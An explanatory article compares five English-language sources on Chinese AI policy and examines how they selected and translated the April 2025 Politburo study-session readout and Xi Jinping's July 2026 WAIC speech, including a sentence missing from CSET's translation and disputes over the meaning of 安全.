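# Sinocism and other English-language sources on Chinese AI policy

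## The five sources and the Chinese documents they work from

Sinocism is an English-language newsletter about China that Bill Bishop, an American former media executive, writes from Washington. It covers Chinese affairs in general, including policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The other four sources focus more narrowly on technology. ChinAI is a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The DigiChina Project at Stanford University publishes translations with expert comment. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, runs a translation service. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

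Foreign officials and researchers rely on such intermediaries because few of them read Chinese. Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies publish a great deal openly, but in Chinese. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, the host remarked that Chinese developers read and even co-author English papers, while very few Western practitioners can keep up with the Chinese ones. His co-host compared this to a one-way mirror. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that Western essays on AI safety circulate freely in Chinese and that large Chinese technology and finance outlets cover them.

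AI models can now translate a Chinese document in seconds, but a reader still has to know which document to look at, who issued it and whether it is binding. The choice of documents may matter more than the wording of the translations. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a study in the journal *Babel*, compared 335 Chinese texts with their English versions in another American archive, Interpret: China. It attributed the archive's slant more to how the institution curated the texts than to departures from the Chinese wording.

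### From leaders' speeches to press commentary

Chinese texts on AI differ widely in authority. Kwan Yee Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk she gave in 2024 for Concordia AI, placed the decisions of top party meetings above binding regulations, and those above voluntary standards. With unofficial writing added at the bottom, the order runs roughly like this:

1. Leaders' speeches, party decisions and readouts set the direction for everyone else. A readout is the official summary of a closed meeting, which state media issue and which is often the only public record of what the leaders said.
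2. Laws and regulations bind companies, though only in their final form.
3. Technical standards turn general duties into tests and procedures. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes many of those on AI safety.
4. Institute reports contain expert opinion and test results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, produces many of them.
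5. Press commentary has whatever weight its author and outlet have: an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's own newspaper, counts for more than a post on a technology site.

The most authoritative Chinese documents tend to be the least detailed. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of top party leaders, produced a blueprint for economic and social policy with a single clause on AI safety. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks and requires each developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Such standards are less voluntary than they sound, because developers must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, before they launch it, and the model has to pass the regulator's standards.

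Foreign readers most easily go wrong by relying on translated drafts, which can make rules look stricter on companies than they are. The regulator's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI required training data and output to be truthful and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model after reports of banned content. The final July text dropped both demands, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* pointed out at the time. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the final 2026 rules on AI companions also left out requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale, but strengthened the protection of children.

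Documents from the same committee can also differ on extreme risks, so a reader who takes any one of them for "China's position" will be partly wrong. In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document that advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. Three months later the committee published the first draft of a national standard based on that document but, as Ng noted, left out those long-term risks. It then wrote about them at length in a separate governance framework.

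Some drafts have no official standing. In August 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law, hoping to influence a statute the government had announced. It proposed a national AI office and permits for the riskiest systems, and its English version looks much like a bill.

### The two meanings of 安全

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking researchers mostly use "AI safety" for preventing severe harm from the systems themselves, including the risk that a system acts outside human control ("loss of control"). "Security" suggests protecting a network or a state against an enemy. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024) lists extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content among the possible meanings of *anquan*. Like some other analysts,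 he writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't show which is meant.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interpreted the plenum's clause on AI safety by its position in the decision. It appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, while AI-generated content is covered in another section. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not tell which ones. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and international norms, while an article in the *People's Daily* came closer to the Western idea of risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The clause can also be translated in different ways. The party's translators wrote "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial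 intelligence", while Sheehan's version, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", suggests the work of a regulator much more strongly.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project interpreted 安全 very differently because he was reading the 2025 standard. The standard's first category of risk is violation of "core socialist values". One of its drafting bodies also helped write a set of sample test questions that treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as undermining national unity. Colville objects to Western writers, including Sheehan, who see Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety converging. Both men have good evidence from the document they each read, but neither document supports a single meaning of 安全 that a reader could apply to other texts.

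Translators are not consistent either. In 2020 CSET used "Security" in the title of a white paper on AI standards, as the list in CSET (2023) shows. In 2023 it used "Safety" for the same word in the title of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). A search of the English titles for "safety" will find the second document but not the first. Ding uses both words, separated by a slash, in the heading of ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

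### Sinocism and ChinAI

Bishop lived in Beijing from 2005 to 2015, after two shorter stays that began in 1989, according to Lowy Institute's *Bill Bishop*. Before that, he co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch. He was already writing Sinocism by the October 2017 party congress, and he now publishes it four times a week. A subscription costs $20 a month or $218 a year, with 70 per cent off for students. Subscriptions are the newsletter's only revenue, so most of it is paywalled.

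The size of Sinocism's audience is uncertain. By his own count, Bishop has nearly 400,000 readers across all his newsletters. He also quotes a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, which reported in 2021 that Sinocism had more than 70,000 subscribers. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions only "thousands of paid subscribers".

Bishop chooses the material himself, based on what he considers the day's important news. Each issue consists of his analysis and commentary, with links to Chinese and English reports. Chinese texts appear mostly as extracts, sometimes in machine translation. Sinocism also covers the economy, elite politics and trade, which limits the space for AI. None of the nine sample issues for prospective subscribers has AI in its title; their subjects include the arrest of a Huawei executive, the outbreak in Wuhan and the party leadership of 2017. A reader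 who wants only AI policy pays for a lot of other coverage, but also sees AI announcements alongside the same week's politics, which specialist newsletters tend to leave out.

ChinAI's author, Ding, was born in Shanghai and grew up in Iowa. He was a student at Oxford when the Centre for the Governance of AI there took him on to write a report about China. He came across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and CAICT, started translating chapters, and emailed them to colleagues. The emails became a newsletter in 2018. Ding is now an assistant professor at George Washington University and still writes ChinAI most weeks. He published eleven issues between 9 March and 26 May 2026, skipping one week.

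All *ChinAI* readers get the same content, and those who can afford it pay voluntarily. The newsletter has more than 14,000 subscribers, according to an undated biography at ChinaFile. Ding is betting that the people with the most insight on many of these questions are Chinese and write in Chinese, according to the statement of purpose reproduced in Newsletterly's *ChinAI Newsletter* entry. He therefore translates think tanks, magazines and bloggers as well as government departments. An issue usually has a short introduction and key passages, with a link to a full translation.

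Every seven or eight issues, Ding presents ten recent articles and lets subscribers vote, by email or comment, for the one he will translate the next week. Paying subscribers' votes count for more. In other weeks he chooses, and he told the McKinsey Global Institute that he picks something he enjoyed reading. The ballot in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from July 2026, included companion robots, a paid tier for the chatbot Doubao and the rivalry between two listed AI companies. One of the ten items, a set of safety test results from CAICT, came from a government think tank. Readers had voted for a CAICT safety item in March, so the method does not exclude policy, but it makes coverage depend on what a few interested people find appealing.

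Ding promises little polish in his translations. In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, he compared them to soup noodles from a hole-in-the-wall shop.

### DigiChina and CSET

The two university projects work more like archives, and both are free. DigiChina, edited by Graham Webster, has published since 2017 and belongs to a programme on geopolitics and technology at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The Ford Foundation provides its major funding, and an AI ethics initiative of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab supported it earlier. DigiChina has no fixed publication schedule. Its staff and contributors translate primary sources on subjects such as data governance, the Cybersecurity Law and AI, and add context. For some texts, it also invites several scholars to comment side by side. It did this for the model AI law of 2023, so readers of the English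 version could also read specialists' assessments of the draft.

CSET's translations go back at least to December 2019. Ben Murphy manages them. He spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, including as a linguist and translation manager, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy* page. CSET says it has an in-house translation team, but it also uses contractors. An outside firm, Etcetera Language Group, translated the 2023 TC260 draft, and Murphy edited the translation.

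That document follows CSET's usual format, with a short introduction followed by the title and author in both languages, the date of the Chinese text, links to it and to an archived copy, the date of the translation, and the names of the translator and editor. A reader who knows some Chinese can check any sentence against the original. CSET translates long documents in full, including the kinds of standards and institute reports that newsletters only summarise. It publishes translations as they are ready and occasionally groups them in short annotated lists, such as *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025). Anyone can request a translation through a public form.

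CSET's choice of texts follows American policy needs to a fair degree. According to its *Funding Policy*, questions from policymakers and other leaders, together with the staff's own ideas, determine the research agenda. The same page lists Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also paid for much research on AI risk, as the only donor above $10 million. Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation gave at least $1 million each, and Microsoft, Apple, Scale AI and Nvidia gave smaller sums. CSET had earlier announced more than $100 million in funding over five years. Nothing suggests that donors pick the texts. But because CSET answers questions from Washington, it has reason to look first at whatever bears on American security, and its publications on Chinese military contracts and dependence on imported technology fit that pattern.

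### Concordia AI's double role

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing, and its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). In the first issue of its newsletter, in 2023, Concordia AI said it was not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group, but the statement does not name its funders.

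The newsletter is free. Concordia AI planned to publish an issue about every two weeks, and roughly did so in September and October 2026. But the brief of 29 October was only number 31, and publishing every two weeks since 2023 would have produced about eighty. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of the current briefs.

A typical item explains the background, describes the content and gives the implications, often with links to both the Chinese and the English text. The summaries follow the documents closely enough to cite article numbers. Full translations are a smaller part of the work and appear on a separate website of writings by Chinese experts. Concordia AI also keeps a database of Chinese governance documents and publishes a long report, *State of AI Safety in China*, whose latest edition came out in July 2026.

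Concordia AI selects material about China's part in reducing AI risks, especially extreme ones, so its summaries can differ in emphasis from the original texts. When it summarised the model AI law that scholars drafted in 2023, it acknowledged in one sentence that the draft was largely about promoting innovation, then devoted its analysis to frontier risks. The summary is accurate and open about its focus, but a reader who skips that sentence will think the draft is more concerned with safety than it is.

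Concordia AI also takes part in the events it reports. It wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated research institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) then used the framework's method to assess models for dangers such as cyberattacks and strategic deception. Shanghai hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), China's largest AI gathering, every July. Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, was a guest at the safety forum Concordia AI held there in 2024 and again at its forum in 2026. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Kwan Yee Ng* also lists engagement with the United Nations, unofficial diplomatic dialogues and writing for the international scientific report on AI safety.

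The advantage is that Concordia AI's staff know the scientists and officials whose documents they explain, and often attend their meetings. The drawback is that the newsletter covers Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), Shanghai AI Lab and the frameworks themselves from a partner's point of view. The clearest example is from autumn 2026. On 10 September the newsletter covered the staged release of Z.AI's model GLM-5.3, and on 30 September Wagner published an essay on whether it is safe for Chinese companies to release their best models openly. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gave guidance on managing the risks of such releases. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, and its acknowledgements include Wagner for his suggestions. These connections are public, and none of them shows that the reporting was slanted.

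Concordia AI wants international cooperation on AI safety, which gives it a reason to notice signs that Chinese leaders share the concern. It also depends on Chinese partners and works under Chinese law, so it probably won't criticize the party sharply, and the absence of such criticism proves little. It does publish unwelcome technical results. In August 2026 it reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

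The five sources also have ties to one another. Concordia AI led the translation of the model AI law that DigiChina published. A 2024 issue of ChinAI recommended CSET's explainers and credited Bishop with spotting an item on state television. Tse is an affiliate of the centre where Ding began translating. When two of the sources give the same reading of a Chinese text, it is worth checking whether one took it from the other.

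| Source | Running since | Who pays | Rhythm and price | Who or what decides the selection | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinocism | 2017 or earlier | Subscribers | Four times a week; $20 a month | Bishop's news judgement | Commentary, links, extracts |
| ChinAI | 2018 | Voluntary payments | About weekly; free | Ding, with occasional reader votes | Key passages and a full translation |
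| DigiChina | 2017 | Mainly the Ford Foundation | No fixed rhythm; free | Editor and contributors | Translations, expert forums |
| CSET translations | 2019 or earlier | Foundations, companies, individuals | No fixed rhythm; free | Policy questions, staff, public requests | Full translations with source details |
| Concordia AI's newsletter | 2023 | Funders not named; no government money, by its own account | About every two weeks at best; free | Relevance to extreme AI risks | Summaries with analysis |

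## The Politburo's AI study session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, held a study session on AI. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures the leaders on one subject, then Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, gives a speech. The lecturer this time was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who specialises in computer vision. Xinhua's readout, issued the next day, is the fullest public account of the meeting.

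The Chinese text, reproduced in Zhejiang Provincial Department of Transport's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, has eight short paragraphs:

1. China should mobilise resources nationwide, rely on itself, put applications first and develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction.
2. Zheng lectured and made suggestions, and the members discussed them.
3. AI is a strategic technology. China's overall capabilities have made a leap, but it still has weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies and must face the gap.
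4. To gain an advantage, China needs breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, and must concentrate resources on high-end chips and basic software. AI should also change how scientists do research.
5. China has abundant data, a complete industrial system, many uses for AI and a huge market. Companies should lead innovation, alongside planned computing infrastructure and more open data.
6. AI needs policy support, from tax and government procurement to finance, as well as AI education at every level and better careers for researchers.
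7. AI brings risks not met before. China should speed up work on laws and ethical rules, build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.
8. AI can be an international public good. China should help the Global South build its capabilities and work towards global rules and standards with broad consensus.

The short text drew so much comment mainly because Xi says little about AI in public. An anonymous author at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, called it one of his very few direct statements on the subject. AI is also the only science and technology topic to have had a second study session, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025). The timing mattered too, because foreign readers were looking for a response to DeepSeek's success and to US restrictions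 on chip sales. A lecturer at a 2013 session said he had needed more than three months to prepare, so planning for this one may have begun in January 2025, just as DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was impressing the world with its models. The United States had by then restricted chip sales to China for more than two years and was preparing a further rule.

As ChinaTalk explains, study sessions usually settle and broadcast the leader's line and seldom introduce new policy. Officials still use the readouts. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry's guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 session. Universities treat the readouts as study material. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a reading guide for all staff and students, lists the AI readout third among twelve required texts for May.

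### What had changed since 2018

The earlier session on AI was on 31 October 2018. Its readout, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), contains much of the 2025 text. Xi called AI a strategic technology, spoke of China's shortcomings, wanted China to control core technologies, and counted on the country's data and large market. He asked for laws and ethical principles, and for AI that was 安全, reliable and controllable.

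In 2025 Xi named high-end chips and basic software, where the 2018 readout had only "critical and core technologies". The emphasis on applications moved into the headline. The paragraph on international cooperation and the systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response were new. But the readout was vaguer about the technology itself. In 2018 Xi listed deep learning, human-machine cooperation and autonomous operation among the new features of AI. The 2025 readout, more than two years after ChatGPT, had nothing on generative AI or large language models.

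The passage on risk hardly grew between 2018 and 2025, taking up two sentences in both years. In 2018 they came near the end of a long paragraph on public services, while in 2025 they form their own paragraph in a shorter text, which makes them somewhat more prominent.

### Chips, companies and Washington

Bishop published the full readout in Sinocism in Chinese and English, preceded by his highlights. He focused on what it meant for companies and for the rivalry with the United States. He read the paragraph on chips as bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese competitor Huawei. Xi wanted AI to spread through the economy "much faster". Bishop thought the closing paragraph, on the Global South, looked like a smart response to the draft AI Diffusion rule, under which Washington planned to sort countries into three tiers of access to AI computing power. He concluded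 that the two countries had reached the point of no return in building separate AI systems, no matter how far the US relaxed its export controls. He translated the paragraph on risk but did not discuss it.

The readout names no company, but his inference about chips is sound because China will want fewer foreign chips if it puts its resources into domestic ones. "Much faster" is his own interpretation, since the paragraph he quotes is about deep integration with industry and gives no timetable. The point of no return is harder to infer from the text, because Xi already wanted core technologies in Chinese hands in 2018, before the chip controls, and in 2025 he also called for countries to align their technical standards.

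Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute went further than Bishop in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of seven short commentaries on the readout. He described the call for domestic chips and software as a direct response to the threat of falling behind in AI, which he thought the leaders probably saw as existential. The timing supports his reading, but the readout does not mention the United States or its controls.

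Bishop also noticed that He Weidong, a Politburo member and one of China's top military officials, was missing from the video of the meeting, and took this as another sign that he was in trouble. None of the specialist AI sources mentioned his absence.

ChinAI did not cover the session, which produced the most authoritative Chinese statement on AI that spring. Its 28 April issue, *New-type AI Storage Research Report*, was the first half of a CAICT report on data storage for AI. The next three issues in its podcast feed were about an American deputy national security adviser, the second half of the storage report, and China's five leading developers of foundation models. None of their titles or featured links concerns the Politburo. CAICT does argue in the storage report that data now matters more than chips or algorithms in setting one company's models apart from another's, which gives some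 substance to the readout's brief line on opening up data.

### The sentence missing from CSET's translation

CSET's translation of the readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is dated 28 April, three days after the session. The full official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), is dated 29 April. Besides its usual introduction, CSET added the Chinese for several key terms and notes on how study sessions work and where to find the 2018 readout. DigiChina based its forum on CSET's translation. The readout was also the first item in ETO's *Xi speaks on AI* (2025), a digest from CSET's project for tracking Chinese technology news.

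CSET's translation, in both the PDF and the web version, is missing a sentence. In the Chinese text, after praising the leap in China's capabilities, Xi says that there are still 短板弱项, shortcomings and weaknesses, in basic theory and key core technologies. CSET names Xinhua's dispatch of 26 April as its source, and China Youth Daily (2025) printed that dispatch with the sentence on 27 April. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, in CSIS's archive Interpret: China, is based on the same dispatch and has the sentence in both Chinese and English. Sinocism and Xinhua's English version also include it. CSET almost certainly dropped it while translating.

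The remaining text is confusing because "We must face disparities head-on" comes right after the leap in capabilities. It doesn't explain what the disparities are, and a reader could take them for social or regional inequality. The omission does limited harm, since the next paragraph calls for breakthroughs in the same fields and CSET's introduction mentions the need for better domestic chips and software. But the missing sentence is the readout's plainest admission of weakness, and American officials who wonder whether export controls are working would want to see it. It would not settle the question, since Xi had also spoken of shortcomings in 2018.

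Some smaller choices in CSET's translation, taken together, also make China look more confident, and less interested in agreement, than it does in the original. CSET writes that China has "completed" its top-level design, where the other translators use "improved", and calls its industrial system "matchless", where the Chinese has "complete". It translates 优势, which Xi wants to win in AI, as "superiority", while Sinocism and CSIS use "advantage". It also omits "broad consensus" from the closing line on global standards. There is no sign that CSET intended this effect. Another error, which turns a stock phrase about technology finance into an instruction to write "financing documents", does not favor any view of China. Haste is a likelier explanation, perhaps along with the lack of a second reader, as Murphy was both translator and editor.

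CSIS also garbled a phrase about companies leading joint work with universities, research institutes and users, rendering it as an "industry-led, research-oriented, application-oriented" system.

No contributor to DigiChina's forum cites the missing sentence. The omission may not explain this, because several used their own translations.

### How new the warning about risk was

The forum's contributors disagreed most about the paragraph on risk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. He thought it also strengthened the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. She noted that the readout does not mention large language models, agents or artificial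 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a middle position. They wrote that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented" and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a high-level document. But they thought the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's policy.

The claim about "unprecedented" depends partly on the English translation. The Chinese text describes the opportunities as 前所未有 ("never existed before") and the risks as 前所未遇 ("never encountered before"). Sinocism, CSET and CSIS use "unprecedented" for both, while Xinhua has risks "not seen before". The difference in meaning is slight. More importantly, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) already contained the words "unprecedented challenges, especially in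 terms of safety and ethics". The declaration was not a speech by Xi, so Wagner and Zhou's statement about the leadership may well be right. Issue 20 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, made the broader claim that the Chinese government had never used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI, which can be true only of the exact phrase.

The monitoring and emergency systems are better evidence of a change, because neither the 2018 readout nor the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety was as specific. But Wagner and Zhou had found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan revised in February 2025, so Xi was probably endorsing work that officials had already begun. The 2025 readout sets no deadline and assigns the work to no agency, so Singer's expectation of "imminent regulatory action" goes beyond the text. Geopolitechs'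 *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, another quick translation with commentary, predicted tighter rules only "in the coming years". Wagner and Zhou noted that the standards bodies already had detailed work plans, and could not tell whether the speech would speed up that work.

Singer's other evidence is weaker. He believed that Xi had borrowed the term "global public good" from international statements on AI safety, such as one that Chinese and foreign scientists issued in Venice in 2024. But "global" comes from Xinhua's English version; the Chinese word is 国际, which Sinocism, CSET and CSIS all translate as "international". ChinaTalk considered some influence plausible but noted this difference and a larger one. The scientists were writing about AI *safety* as a public good, because everyone gains when a shared danger shrinks, whereas Xi was talking about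 the benefits of AI itself, in a paragraph on bringing the technology to poorer countries.

Commentators also drew conclusions from the choice of lecturer. Concordia AI reported that Zheng had rarely discussed large models in public, which Toner took as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in them. ChinaTalk noted that Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword, and that Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. It concluded that Xi's chosen experts take the dangers seriously. Two lecturers in seven years are weak evidence for either view, and the readout does not include what Zheng told the leaders.

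Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute argued that Chinese policymakers tacitly supported AGI, starting from Xi's call for a "paradigm shift". In the original Chinese, however, Xi called for a shift in the paradigm of scientific research (科研范式). He was talking about scientists using AI, so the phrase gives her argument little support.

Wagner and Zhou's judgement in the forum fits the text best. It is also more restrained than the AI Safety in China item, whose headline calls the session the first dedicated meeting on "AI development and safety" in seven years. The official theme was 发展和监管 (development and regulation) and did not include the word 安全 (safety). The summary under the headline is more balanced and gives more space to development than to safety.

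### Three phrases in translation

Translators differ most over the party's stock phrases, which have settled meanings in Chinese and no obvious English equivalents.

| Source | 新型举国体制 | 自主可控 | 安全、可靠、可控 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide" | "autonomous, controllable" | "safety, reliability and controllability" |
| Sinocism | "new type of nationwide system" | "independent, controllable" | "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
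| CSET | "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" | "autonomously controllable" | "safety, reliability, and controllability" |
| CSIS | "new national system" | "autonomous, controllable" | "safety, reliability, and controllability" |
| DigiChina (forum contributors) | "new 'whole-of-nation' approach" | "independent/indigenous and controllable" | "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| AI Safety in China | Not mentioned | "self-reliance" (paraphrase) | "safe, reliable, and controllable" |

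新型举国体制 is the party's name for using the whole country's resources to develop a technology. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, explained in the forum that under this approach the government provides organisation and resources but accepts that the market has to deliver the breakthroughs. Readers couldn't guess this from the translation "new national system". CSET's translation is clumsy, but it keeps the idea of mobilisation and gives the Chinese beside it, so readers can look the term up.

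The term 自主可控 concerns dependence on foreign suppliers. Webster, DigiChina's editor, wrote in a note that 自主 clearly means independent of troublesome foreign dependencies or interference. CSET translates 自主可控 as "autonomously controllable," which in a text on AI could suggest a machine that controls itself.

The same word for "controllable", 可控, appears in 安全、可靠、可控, but there it means that AI has to stay under control. When the minister of state security used this slogan in an essay in April 2025, AI Safety in China took it as a hint that he was concerned about loss of control. He may have been, but the slogan doesn't show it, because Xi had used it in 2018, long before today's models. Xi's words on loss of control in July 2026 are much stronger evidence.

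In 2018, DigiChina translated 安全 in the slogan as "secure", giving "secure, reliable, and controllable". The Chinese phrase was the same in 2025, but a reader who compares the English versions might think the leadership had moved from security to safety. "Secure" was reasonable in 2018 because Xi mentioned national security in the same sentence. In 2025 the slogan follows the mention of monitoring and emergency systems, so "safe" fits better, though Webster noted in the forum that "secure" was still possible.

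## Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, his first appearance there. Premier Li Qiang had given the opening remarks in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Xi's earlier long statements on AI, including the one at the April 2025 study session, had reached the public only as summaries. The government released the full text of the WAIC speech the same day, in Chinese and English, so analysts could debate his actual words. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Matt Sheehan called it Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date.

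On 16 July, the day before the speech, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Li had proposed the organization at the 2025 conference (Geopolitechs, 2025). Also on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July so that others could run and modify K3. In the company's own tests, K3 came close to the leading American models on several coding and agent tasks but did not beat them on every task, according to the podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (Sinica, 2026).

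### What Xi said

The official text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), makes four main points. On openness, Xi said countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and use AI throughout industry. On risk, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". In the same paragraph he opposed stretching the idea of national security, which Sheehan took as a dig at the United States. His other two points were about protecting cultural diversity and global rules, with a strong role for the United Nations and help for the Global South. He promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

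The list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency systems closely matches the April 2025 readout, but the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) was not in that readout. Sheehan traced it to the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a 2025 Chinese document. In the framework, inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flaws in models or poor training data. Secondary risks are the wider harms that follow from its use and misuse, up to catastrophic ones. The official English version left out the word "secondary", so the link is easier to find in Chinese.

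The most discussed passage came near the end. Xi quoted a classical saying about adapting to circumstances and then said that, with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控). In the Chinese, which is stronger, the faster AI develops, the more promptly those measures have to improve. Sheehan gave a literal translation to show this. He also suggested that Xi used the classical saying to keep the option to change course, though he admitted he might be over-reading it.

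Elsewhere, the official English version makes China sound more concerned with safety than the Chinese does. Xi used a stock phrase, 发展和安全并重, which gives equal weight to development and 安全 (safety and security). The English version, "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", drops the equal weighting. Sheehan recognised the stock phrase, but his gloss, "equal emphasis on safety and security", also fails to convey that development gets equal weight.

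The official summaries of the speech omit its closing warning. The foreign ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), includes "inherent and secondary risks" but not "loss of control". Xinhua's shorter report, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), includes neither phrase. If Xi had spoken at a closed meeting and the ministry's summary had been the only record, foreign analysts would not have known that he said "loss of control". Readouts of earlier meetings may have similar omissions, so the absence of a phrase from a readout is poor evidence that Xi did not use it.

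### Sinocism before and after the speech

Bill Bishop began covering the speech four days beforehand in *Xi to speak at WAIC* (2026), the Sinocism issue of 13 July. He noted that Xi's attendance was an upgrade for the conference, since the most senior speaker in earlier years had been the premier. He correctly expected to hear a lot about how China would help the rest of the world benefit from AI. The next day, in *Ma Xingrui case; Trade data; Themes for Xi's WAIC speech* (2026), he quoted a *People's Daily* commentary that contrasted "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power as scarce resources to hoard, with "water-flow thinking", which treats AI as a public good.

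The issue of 16 July, *WAIC; Another order for AI; Kimi's new model* (2026), opened with three items on AI. The first was the signing of the WAICO agreement. The second was an essay from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV, which argued that closed models, paid access and restricted computing power keep other countries dependent on a few technology owners, and that China wanted "another order" built on open source. The third was Kimi K3, which Bishop called a "monster new model". He assumed that Moonshot had coordinated the release with the authorities, though he cited no evidence beyond the timing. By grouping the items, he showed how a diplomatic project, a propaganda line and a commercial product supported one another that week, which a newsletter only about AI safety might not have done.

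After the speech, Bishop focused mostly on K3 and Washington. The notes to *Kimi Madness; Xi's AI Vision and US Questions*, an episode of his podcast Sharp China, begin with the model, the worries of investors and policymakers, and an "incoherent" American approach to open-source AI. Xi's keynote comes after that, under China's "coherent messaging to the world". By 22 July, the AI story among the top items in *Wang Huning tours Tibet; US government officials go after Moonshot* (2026) was about American retaliation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model by training K3 on its outputs. The Treasury secretary had said sanctions were an option. Bishop thought action was likely if officials persuaded President Trump that Chinese labs threatened the stock market. He wanted Moonshot to release the weights and say what hardware it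 had used.

The emphasis is much the same as in April 2025, but Xi did give others material for the debate on risk. *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, ran an essay called "Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans" in the week of the speech. Bishop posted a translation, and Sheehan pointed his readers to it.

### Translation by Claude

Sinocism also published the speech itself in Chinese and English, as *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026). The label at the top reads "Translated by Claude, edited by Sinocism.com", referring to Anthropic's AI model. Each English paragraph appears next to its Chinese original, so bilingual readers can check the translation, but the label does not show how much the editor changed.

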